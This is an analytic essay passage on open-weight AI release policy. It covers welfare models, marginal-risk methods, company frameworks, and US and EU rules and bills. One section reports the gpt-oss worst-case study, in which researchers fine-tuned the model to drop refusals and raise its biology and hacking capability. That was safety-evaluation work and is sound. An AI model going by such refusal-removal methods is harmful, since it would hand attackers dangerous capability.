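The wider benefits of openness, b, count in a policy's favor every year. They include privacy, independence from a supplier and research that needs the weights. Commey sets b at 0.08 a year for controlled access, 0.17 during a defender-first window, 0.34 for safeguarded open weights and 0.40 for minimally restricted ones.

Harm from the capability gap counts against a policy. The gap is what the capability is worth to sophisticated adversaries minus what it is worth to defenders, including the extra value of wide participation. Each side counts only once it has the capability, and adversaries start 0.05 ahead. Yearly harm then follows a curve:

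h(gap) = ln(1 + e^(1.6 × gap)) / 1.6

Harm is 0.43 a year when the two sides are level, 1.11 when adversaries are one unit ahead and 0.11 when defenders are one unit ahead. Falling one unit behind therefore adds about twice as much harm for defenders as a one-unit lead removes.

Opportunistic misuse, m, has its own term because release mainly changes how many low-resource attackers there are. The yearly loss from it is 0.62 with minimally restricted weights, 0.24 with safeguarded weights and 0.02 while the developer controls access.

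The irreversibility cost, I, applies once, on the day the weights are released. It covers only losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights, such as harm from a danger that researchers discover a year later. It is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted ones and zero for controlled access.

The welfare score discounts the yearly amounts at the rate ρ, adds them up and subtracts the one-time cost:

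W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) × (b − h − m) dt − I

Under safeguarded open weights, nothing changes after the first day, so the integral is the yearly balance divided by ρ. The gap is 0.05 + 1.10 − 1.305 = −0.155, which gives a yearly harm of 0.3605. The yearly balance is 0.34 − 0.3605 − 0.2356 = −0.2561. Dividing by ρ = 0.35 gives −0.73, and subtracting 0.38 gives −1.11.

The next table breaks down all four baseline scores in the same way. The totals are Commey's, and the parts are new calculations from the same inputs.

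| | Defender-first window (1.72 years) | Safeguarded open weights | Controlled access | Minimally restricted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider benefits | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 1.14 |
| Harm from the capability gap | −1.04 | −1.03 | −1.62 | −0.81 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.40 | −0.67 | −0.07 | −1.77 |
| Irreversibility cost | −0.21 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.52 |
| Cost of making others wait | −0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
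| Total | −1.067 | −1.112 | −1.459 | −1.955 |

Attackers and defenders would still fight if nobody had the model, and the same formula gives that world a score of −1.31. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that the model does more harm than good. The two leading policies score better than −1.31, and the other two score worse.

Controlled access nearly eliminates misuse but causes the most harm from the access gap, mainly because defenders wait longer than sophisticated adversaries do. Minimally restricted weights benefit defenders most, but opportunistic misuse outweighs that benefit.

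### How fast adversaries must be for release to win

Controlled access achieves less when sophisticated adversaries can find substitutes more easily. Commey's Proposition 3 gives the substitution rate above which open release does better. The proposition uses a simpler version of the model in which each unit of capability adversaries have does the same harm, α, whatever the size of the gap.

After an open release, adversaries do αq harm a year, where q is the capability's usefulness to them, or αq/ρ in total. Under controlled access they still have the capability for a share λ/(λ + ρ) of discounted time, as the formula for waiting times implies, and do that share of the harm anyway. Let G be the lead that controlled access would have if adversaries could never find a substitute. Its actual lead is

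lead = G − (αq/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

Now let θ be G divided by αq/ρ. It measures how far ahead control would be with adversaries shut out completely, as a fraction of all the harm they could do with the capability. The lead reaches zero when λ/(λ + ρ) = θ, and solving for λ gives the threshold:

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

So θ is also a break-even share of time. If θ is 0.75, release becomes the better policy once adversaries would have the capability for more than three quarters of discounted time even if the developer withheld it. With ρ at 0.35:

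| θ | Threshold rate λ* | Average wait at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.525 a year | 23 months |
| 0.75 | 1.05 a year | 11 months |
| 0.90 | 3.15 a year | 4 months |

The threshold rises steeply as θ approaches 1. It triples when θ goes from 0.75 to 0.90, and no one has measured θ nearly precisely enough to distinguish those two values.

There is no threshold when θ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or the irreversibility cost is then so large that control is the better policy even if adversaries get a substitute on the first day. There is also none when θ is zero or less, because the benefits of openness then justify release even if adversaries would never have found a substitute.

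If each unit of capability does or prevents 0.5 units of harm, which is the slope of the curve when the two sides are level, the baseline inputs give safeguarded open weights a θ of about 0.60 and a threshold of 0.53, so release wins at Commey's rate of 0.95. The result depends heavily on the safeguards. If they deter 10% of opportunistic misuse instead of the assumed 62%, θ rises to 1.19 and control wins whatever the rate. The turning point is about 27% deterrence. Doubling the yearly benefits of safeguarded release, from 0.34 to 0.68, would push θ just below zero.

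Measured lags between open and closed models determine the ranking only for some values of θ. Treated as average waits, lags of three to ten months imply that adversaries would have the capability for between 92% and 77% of discounted time even without release. Release therefore ranks higher throughout this range if θ is below 0.77, and control ranks higher if θ is above 0.92. Between those values, the ranking depends on which measurement one trusts. DeepSeek's own tests put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the best US models, which corresponds to 94%. CAISI, which used some tests that DeepSeek had not seen, put it eight months behind, which corresponds to 81%. At θ = 0.9, release ranks higher on DeepSeek's figure and control ranks higher on CAISI's.

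Proposition 3 holds the defenders' rate fixed, but a rival's open model also gives defenders a substitute, so they lose less under controlled access. If both sides found substitutes at a rate of 3 a year, θ in the example would rise to 0.82 and the threshold to 1.6. The adversaries' rate would still be well above the threshold, so release would still come out ahead, but by less than it does when the threshold is held fixed.

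### What many defenders add

Commey's Proposition 4 concerns the value of wide participation by defenders. Raising that value favors open release whenever

(1 − f) × reach under open release > λ_D/(λ_D + ρ) × reach under controlled access

where f is the share of defensive value that safeguards cost defenders. At the baseline, 0.87 is far above 0.12, so the condition holds easily. It would fail only if publishing the weights brought in hardly any defenders beyond those whom controlled access already reaches.

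How much participation is worth matters more than whether the condition holds. Repeating the example with three values gives the following thresholds.

| Value of wide participation | θ | Threshold rate λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.84 a year |
| 0.55 (baseline) | 0.60 | 0.53 a year |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.20 a year |

At the lowest value, adversaries with a rate of 0.95 fall below the threshold and control comes out ahead. This quantity underlies the disagreement between Clem Delangue of Hugging Face and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI over how much open models help defenders. Papadatos told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The backlog of unpatched reports from Anthropic's scans supports a low value where volunteers are short of time.

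### An adversary that already has the capability

Suppose a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding the new one no longer affects what that state can do. Commey shows that safeguarded release is then better than controlled access when

gain in wider benefits + harm that defenders prevent − added opportunistic misuse > ρ × added irreversibility cost

With the baseline inputs, the left side is 0.26 + 0.38 − 0.21 = 0.43 a year and the right side is 0.13, so release is better by a wide margin. The 0.38 is newly calculated from the harm curve.

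Opportunistic attackers can still reverse the result. If the safeguards deter less than about 15% of misuse, control is the better policy even though the state gains nothing from release. The case also covers only adversaries that already have a substitute. A second state or a criminal group without one would gain from publication, so a developer can't treat one well-equipped rival as representative of all adversaries.

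### Two thousand sets of inputs

At the baseline, the defender-first window scores less than 0.05 higher than safeguarded open weights. To test how much the ranking depends on the inputs, Commey varied thirteen inputs at once, using 2,048 combinations spread evenly over chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights scored highest in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

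These shares show the fraction of the chosen combinations that each policy wins, not the probability that it is best. Unrealistic combinations count as much as realistic ones. Commey repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges. For example, yearly opportunistic misuse ran from 0.25 to 1.10 in the narrow set and from 0 to 1.80 in the wide one. Changing only the ranges moved controlled access from 7.7% of combinations in the narrow set to 32.3% in the wide one, where safeguarded open weights won 33.4%.

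The patterns within the 2,048 combinations are more informative. This table shows how often controlled access wins at each end of an input's range.

| Input | Lowest quarter of the range | Highest quarter of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of the other policies over controlled access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time losses under controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
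| Speed of adversaries' substitution | 25.3% | 12.9% |

Misuse and benefits matter about two to three times as much as the speed of substitution, which is the subject of most public argument about open models. The one-time losses under controlled access, which the baseline sets to zero, matter about as much as speed. They include a break-in at the provider, political interference with access, and a failure that hits every customer at once.

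All three sets of ranges also leave out an important case, the well-staffed company that starts using new open models quickly. Even in the wide set, the defenders' substitution rate never exceeds 1.5 a year, so the average wait is at least eight months, while most measured lags are between four and seven months. Slow adoption could justify assuming a longer wait for hospitals.

### What the long window gains

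The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, much longer than the 12 or 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues recommend. The difference between the window's score and that of immediate safeguarded release shows why the window is so long.

| Effect of waiting 1.72 years | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse starts later | +0.272 |
| Irreversibility cost falls later | +0.172 |
| Wider benefits start later | −0.220 |
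| Others wait for the model | −0.172 |
| Harm from the capability gap | −0.008 |

Any benefit from a head start should appear in the last row, which is slightly negative. Selected defenders reduce harm once they have deployed protection, but they take nearly five months on average to do so and reach only about half as far as an open release would. Over the whole window, the harm they prevent roughly offsets the loss of everyone else's participation. In Landolt and colleagues' game, by contrast, the entire gain comes from the gap between defender and attacker.

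Postponing misuse is a real benefit because it means 1.72 years with fewer attacks. The benefit of postponing the irreversibility cost is more doubtful. Weights released later are just as impossible to recall, and waiting reduces this cost only because a discount rate of 35% a year makes a loss in 1.72 years count for 55% of the same loss today. If the formula counted the cost in full whenever the weights were released, no window of any length would beat immediate release. Waiting could still reduce the loss if defenders used the time to make systems more robust, but the formula keeps it at 0.38 regardless.

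The defenders' head start still matters. If the selected defenders never turned access into protection, the best window would also be zero, because adversaries would find substitutes while nobody was better defended. At the baseline, the best window is longer than zero only if defenders use their access to build protection and later losses are discounted.

The exact length of the best window means little, and Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation. A two-year window scores only 0.002 less than the best one, and a one-year window about 0.015 less. With yearly misuse at 1.10, the best window at every substitution speed is two years, the longest Commey allowed, so a higher limit would have produced a longer window.

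In the same equations, the window also loses its lead to immediate safeguarded release once adversaries' average wait for a substitute falls below about nine months. The following figures are new calculations with the other inputs unchanged.

| When adversaries find a substitute | Best window | Lead over immediate safeguarded release |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, 12.6 months on average (baseline) | 1.72 years | 0.04 |
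| Constant rate, 7 months on average | None | 0 |
| Constant rate, 4 months on average | None | 0 |
| After exactly 7 months | 7 months | 0.07 |
| After exactly 4 months | 4 months | 0.03 |

The ranking depends more on how predictable adversaries' wait for access is than on its average length. If adversaries must wait for the next open model and its release date is known, an early-access window for selected defenders that closes on that date beats immediate release. If some adversaries can steal or rent access at any time, immediate release does slightly better. The constant-rate rows slightly understate the window's benefit, because Commey's calculation ignores substitutes that unselected defenders find while it lasts. Counting those substitutes generously makes the four-month and seven-month cases near ties.

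The short window often wins narrowly. Of its 642 wins, 118 are by less than 0.01, while the median margin between the best policy and the runner-up across all 2,048 combinations is 0.227. A developer choosing between a short window and safeguarded release may therefore lose little by choosing wrongly, provided the inputs are roughly right.

### Inputs that nobody has estimated

Commey estimated none of the inputs from data and calls the ordering of benefits across policies the most consequential structural assumption. The baseline assumes that more openness always brings more benefit, and the 2,048 combinations change the size of the differences but not the order. If all four policies brought the same wider benefits, controlled access would come first, at −1.46, ahead of a two-year window at −1.57 and safeguarded open weights at −1.85. For controlled access to rank first, the other policies'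 advantage in benefits would have to shrink to about a fifth of its assumed size.

The order itself is open to question, because controlled access could benefit part of the population more than open weights. A hospital that rents an open model from a hosting company gets some of the independence that counts in favor of openness in this ordering, but its data still goes to an outside company. A small business with no technical staff may get more from a hosted model that its developer keeps up to date.

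The case for caution depends mostly on the irreversibility cost, which would have to roughly triple, from 0.38 to about 1.17, before controlled access beat a two-year window. A far larger figure is reasonable for someone who thinks a published AI model could help cause a catastrophe. The policy model can't be used to settle who is right, because it takes the social cost of a catastrophe as an input.

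The assumption that sophisticated adversaries gain equally from both kinds of open weights can fail when a developer filters the training data. If filtering cut the capability's usefulness to sophisticated adversaries from 1.10 to 0.90 without reducing its usefulness to defenders, safeguarded open weights would score −0.88 and no window would improve on that. If filtering also cut its usefulness to defenders by 0.20, the score would be −1.08, a gain of only 0.03. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro don't show which case is closer to the truth.

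Three other inputs, the discount rate, the shape of the harm curve and the reach of each group of defenders, stay fixed in all the combinations. The reach figures are less certain than fixing them implies. Open release has a reach of 1.00, which assumes that every defender takes part, but few small defenders have the hardware or staff to run a model like Kimi K3.

### When openness changes the race

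The welfare comparison starts after a developer has finished a model and ranks policies by their effect on society, but developers rank them differently. Commey points out that restricting access brings a company subscription revenue and customer data whether or not the restriction protects anyone. A company that wants its model to become a standard or undercut a competitor's product can gain from publishing it even when the resulting misuse harms others.

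*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats the decision to open a model as part of a race to build better AI. Opening a model improves the developer's position in the race, because outsiders fix bugs, build extensions and want to work there, but it also improves the position of every rival that learns from the release. A developer's payoff is its position minus that of its best rival, so it opens its model only if its own gain is at least as large as the boost to whichever rival ends up strongest.

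In an invented example, three developers score 10, 9 and 5. If the last one releases openly, it might gain 2 and give each rival only 0.5, because they already know most of what it would share. Its distance from the leader shrinks from 5 to 3.5. If the leader releases openly, it also gains 2 but gives each rival 3, so the runner-up draws level at 12. Trailing developers therefore have a reason to publish when everyone else is closed, while leaders usually do not. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model, likewise finds that a larger quality lead over open alternatives favors staying closed, and that a company with a widening lead may want to make the open community less efficient.

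This matters for the substitution rates, which the welfare comparison takes as given. If trailing developers publish because they are trailing, a leader that withholds its model should expect open substitutes to keep arriving as long as capable rivals trail it. Publishing a model now could also help rivals build their next models sooner, which would shorten the delay that withholding a later model could achieve. Commey's irreversibility cost could include that effect, but the baseline figure of 0.38 doesn't separate it out.

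Open release could slow the race instead. In *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that free models probably make racing less profitable, since a company can charge only for what its model does better than the free one. A company might then aim to stay just slightly ahead, or race harder to restore its margin, depending on how revenue grows with the size of its lead.

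The two models define "welfare" differently. Mladenovic and colleagues define it as the total scientific progress of all developers, with no term for misuse. As long as opening an AI model helps someone and sets nobody back, each release adds to that total, so their measure is highest when everyone publishes everything. That conclusion doesn't cover an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws. Their prediction of who will publish doesn't depend on how welfare is defined. A planner who wants a dangerous capability withheld would need to change the incentives of developers that are behind as well as those of the leader.

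## How are existing open models used as the reference point in release decisions?

An imagined open release is useful for comparing policies, but a developer about to publish a real model, or a government deciding whether to allow it, usually asks only how much the model would add to what people can already download. The danger it would add is called the marginal risk of the release. If a free model can already write the same exploits, a second one gives attackers little extra help.

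### One kind of misuse at a time

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of marginal risk for open models, defining it as the extent to which they raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. The analyst takes one kind of misuse, identifies the threat and who poses it, and describes the risks and defenses that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and writes down the assumptions.

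Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these six steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until it fails. But they judged it considerable for sexualized images of real people made without consent. Users can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and many such generators run on a phone.

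An analyst can compare open release with hosted release as well as with the world as it is. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, since its safeguards can fail too. They acknowledge that the method cannot settle a release decision alone, because it does not weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers.

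Their conclusion about hacking has held up poorly. In February 2024, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. Their conclusion also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defense. By autumn 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was producing working attacks almost as often as the restricted Claude Mythos on Anthropic's tests.

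In 2024 the point of comparison was mostly web search and older security tools, but now it is mostly other open models. This makes each new release look less risky, and developers themselves move the baseline by releasing models.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the rule to gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had typically reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker will modify the model first. They therefore did the same, training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

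The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while largely preserving its abilities. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on expert questions and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden string, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

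They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, toward creating a known biological threat.

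| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to look up | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
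| Four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The malicious training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. The original model never refused the hacking tasks and mostly failed for general reasons such as poor use of time. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They think a well-funded attacker could manage that in private, for instance when searching open-source code, but that so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

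OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company considered two questions in its release decision. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and the second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both, the second time because another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most tests. For hacking, the decision therefore depended on the model's absolute capability, not on a comparison with existing open models.

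The biology comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers did not give its rivals the same malicious training. It also considers only scores, so a model that matched its rivals' scores on cheaper hardware would count as adding no risk, even though it would make the capability available to more people. The baseline changed during the work as well. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the outside tests do not include them.

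### Company rules that depend on rivals

Developers have also written comparisons with other developers' models into their standing rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High-capability system without comparable protections. OpenAI may do so only if it announces the change, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

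Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision in a footnote, on the grounds that the extra risk from its own model would then be small. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta built the comparison into its danger thresholds, which concern outcomes that a model would "uniquely enable", so help available elsewhere counts for less. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may be out of date.

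OpenAI's last condition is easy to meet when the rival's model has open weights. Almost any hosted service with monitoring is more protective than a file that anyone can download and alter, so OpenAI could cut its safeguards substantially and still meet the condition. The requirement not to raise overall risk limits OpenAI more, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

Özcan and colleagues describe a situation in July 2025 in which one company could consider a model too dangerous to publish while another published its equivalent with minimal evaluation. Without common standards, outsiders could not check whether either company was following its own framework. Under clauses like OpenAI's, the less careful company's release can then give the more careful one a reason to do less.

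### Ten small steps

Wallace and colleagues warn against judging a release only by what it adds beyond existing open models. A series of open releases could raise capabilities to high or critical levels without any single release making a clear jump, so they recommend considering absolute risk too.

If a rule allows any release that exceeds the best existing open model by no more than 5%, then after n releases the best open model can reach 1.05ⁿ times the starting level.

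| Release | Rise over the previous best open model | Rise over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 3rd | 5% | 16% |
| 4th | 5% | 22% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

Every release passes without anyone cheating. The percentages are only illustrative, because a 5% higher score on a capability test does not mean 5% more harm. Harm could rise much faster than the score if the last few points reflect the abilities a novice needs to finish an attack.

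One reply is for a regulator to freeze the comparison at the open models of a certain month and allow a total rise of 20%, in which case the fourth release would fail. This works until someone beyond the regulator's reach publishes a model 30% above the frozen level. Refusing a model at 31% would then prevent almost no harm and deny defenders any benefit from it. The frozen baseline also becomes outdated as defenses improve.

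Even OpenAI's absolute threshold can shift over time. It depends on how much a model helps a novice beyond what the novice could do otherwise, and free tools keep increasing what novices can do without the model. Unless OpenAI keeps the same baseline for the unaided novice, a model that would have counted as High in 2025 might not count later.

Another reply is to count cumulative risk by giving all developers one shared risk allowance. This is closer to the risk the public faces, but the first developers to publish would use up the allowance, and somebody would need the authority to divide it. A shared allowance puts into practice Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to make the decision one would want the whole field to make.

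Developers can also measure how much sooner a release gives attackers a capability, instead of how much it raises the level. Suppose that rivals' open models would improve by 5% every two months anyway. A developer that publishes every two months, always one step ahead of them, reaches the 63% level with its tenth release, but attackers are never more than two months ahead of where they would have been. If ten developers instead publish within a single month, each citing the one before, the relative rule treats the case the same way, but attackers get within that month what would otherwise have taken about twenty months.

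Measuring how much sooner a release gives adversaries a capability also lets defenders compare that time with the months they need for patching. But it requires a forecast of what rivals would have published, and testers disagree by two to three months even about the lag of a model that already exists. If every developer assumes that another would have published anyway, nobody counts the rise in what open models can do. The most workable combination is probably an absolute ceiling on capability, with releases below it judged by how much sooner they give adversaries access. OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss come close to that, though the second concerned the level of capability rather than time.

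### What the US and EU rules cover

No US federal law governs when developers may publish model weights. R&D World reports that the executive order of 2 June 2026 creates a voluntary framework for government review of models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The administration decides which models the framework covers, based on their hacking ability as scored on a classified test.

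That trigger does not depend on whether the weights are open. R&D World thought in June that the cheap open models were below the threshold for the time being, and The Next Web later relayed a report that the framework did not cover open models so far. That could change on ability alone, given how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos. But the procedure suits hosted models, because it comes before a release to trusted partners, a stage that an immediate open release skips. Chinese developers also have little reason to give a model to US agencies.

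A second voluntary arrangement followed in September. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and a White House body has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, objects that profit and competition make voluntary safeguards hard to sustain, because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when rivals do could weaken them in this way.

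Some US states have gone further. Tam's *United States* lists a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents; a New York law that takes effect in January 2027; and annual audits in Illinois from 2028.

California's law also limits the baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's open model, which removes the moving baseline, at least for information. U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), as the bill stood in July, uses similar language in its main definition, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,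 or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. This again raises the question of marginal risk, which is whether a model contributes materially when a free one would have done the same.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and it applies to foreign developers that put a model on the European market. Kapoor and colleagues note that it partly exempts open models, but not those that pose systemic risk, which the act presumes above a certain amount of training computation. Özcan and colleagues explain that the accompanying code of practice, which developers may follow to show compliance, takes into account how hard it is to monitor published weights. It steers open developers toward safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to those who build on the model.

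Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order is powerful against a hosted model. It can also stop the developer of an open model from distributing more copies, but everyone who has already downloaded the weights keeps them.

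### Bills in Congress

Approval before release avoids that problem, and by December 2026 Congress had a bill that would require it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two others. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table adds a fourth bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and none of the four is law.

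| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model; independent organizations do the testing |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Also relies on independent organizations; sets no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use; allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
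| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Lets the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system |

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalizes the administration's current approach, which suggests that the voluntary reviews already work somewhat like approvals. For open weights, the timing of a review matters more than whether it is called voluntary or an approval, because a regulator usually cannot change the outcome after publication.

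The AI Kill Switch Act would be hard to apply to open models. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away may never earn that much. Even if it did, it could switch off its own service but not the copies on other people's machines.

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. At the measured lags, open models would have caught up with the closed models available at its passage well before then. All four bills are also limited by US jurisdiction. A US licensing rule can stop an American company from publishing a model, but Z.ai or Moonshot could then match it and publish from China. An approval system would still have to decide whether such foreign models should count in the baseline.

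The political outlook is uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the Associated Press reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

### Proposals for opening models on conditions

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment. They say a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, and should otherwise restrict or withhold it. They also want governments to invest in public preparedness. They argue against treating open models as one category, because some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times the size of others.

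Under marginal risk, a developer need only show that its model adds little risk beyond that of models already available. Under the tiered approach, it has to show that the model is safe enough to publish, whatever others have done. Trained refusals would be weak evidence because users can remove them, and Özcan and colleagues add that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it. The evidence would have to come from low capability, filtered training data or better protections than developers have now. The drawback is that a careful developer might withhold a model while a less careful one publishes its equal.

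The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by contrast, argues that American companies publish too little. Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The think tank attributes this partly to price and partly to American releases being one-offs that developers cannot plan around. The leading labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The think tank proposes that labs claiming this protection commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

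Existing open models play two conflicting roles in this plan. The American release has to beat the Chinese models to win users, so those models set a floor on its capability. If the independent evaluators judge marginal risk, the same models also set a ceiling. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the range between the two is narrow. It would be wider if a model could win on price, reliability or general coding while staying behind on hacking, which is roughly what Moonshot attempted by filtering the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The release schedule is also less predictable than it sounds because it depends on passing an evaluation, and the most capable models are the most likely to miss their date.

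### The argument over open weights in 2026

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security writer Joshua Saxe (2026) argues for wide access to both hosted and open models. Saxe reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Saxe also argues that a skilled team can already break into any organization it chooses, so a better model adds little to its reach. Attackers also tend to avoid hosted models, where the provider may catch them, and use open ones that are only months behind. Saxe wants hosted hacking capability to be widely available under monitoring.

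Saxe uses an unusual baseline for open weights, a world in which American labs have stopped publishing strong models and Chinese ones run commands on servers everywhere. Saxe considers that a greater danger than what attackers would gain from American releases. Evidence for this concern collected by the Manhattan Institute includes a 2025 test by the security company CrowdStrike, in which mentioning topics such as Tibet made DeepSeek's R1 model up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws. But there is no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in a Chinese model.

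Saxe wrote on 1 July 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and before GLM-5.3, and relied partly on there having been no AI-driven crisis by then. The argument about skilled teams is stronger, but it covers only sophisticated adversaries. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who opposes open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, is concerned about others, such as ransomware crews. According to The Next Web, Papadatos also said, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," meaning that safeguards matter as much as the model. If so, a baseline of test scores misses part of the danger, because two models with equal scores can differ greatly in which requests they refuse.

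Companies took sides in July, as US officials were considering a ban on American firms using Chinese open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open weights, and pointed out that closed-model labs stand to benefit from scrutiny of open models. An open letter in favor of open weights followed two days later. It had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Lichtenberg, 2026), and more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI.

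Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can control or easily trace modified copies. It still argues against prohibition, because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, a few closed providers would be single points of failure, and outside researchers can find flaws in models they can inspect. It calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms, without assuming that closed systems are safer, which is close to Kapoor and colleagues' advice about baselines. Many signatories, including Nvidia and Baseten, earn money when customers run open models. Several organizations that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview also signed, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Mozilla, so an organization can support both selective access and open weights.

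Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and that stopping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate businesses. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and doubts the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might quickly help someone weaponize a virus, while a defense takes years to develop and distribute. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

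Amodei's other two measures, keeping advanced chips out of China and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, apply before any weights exist. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

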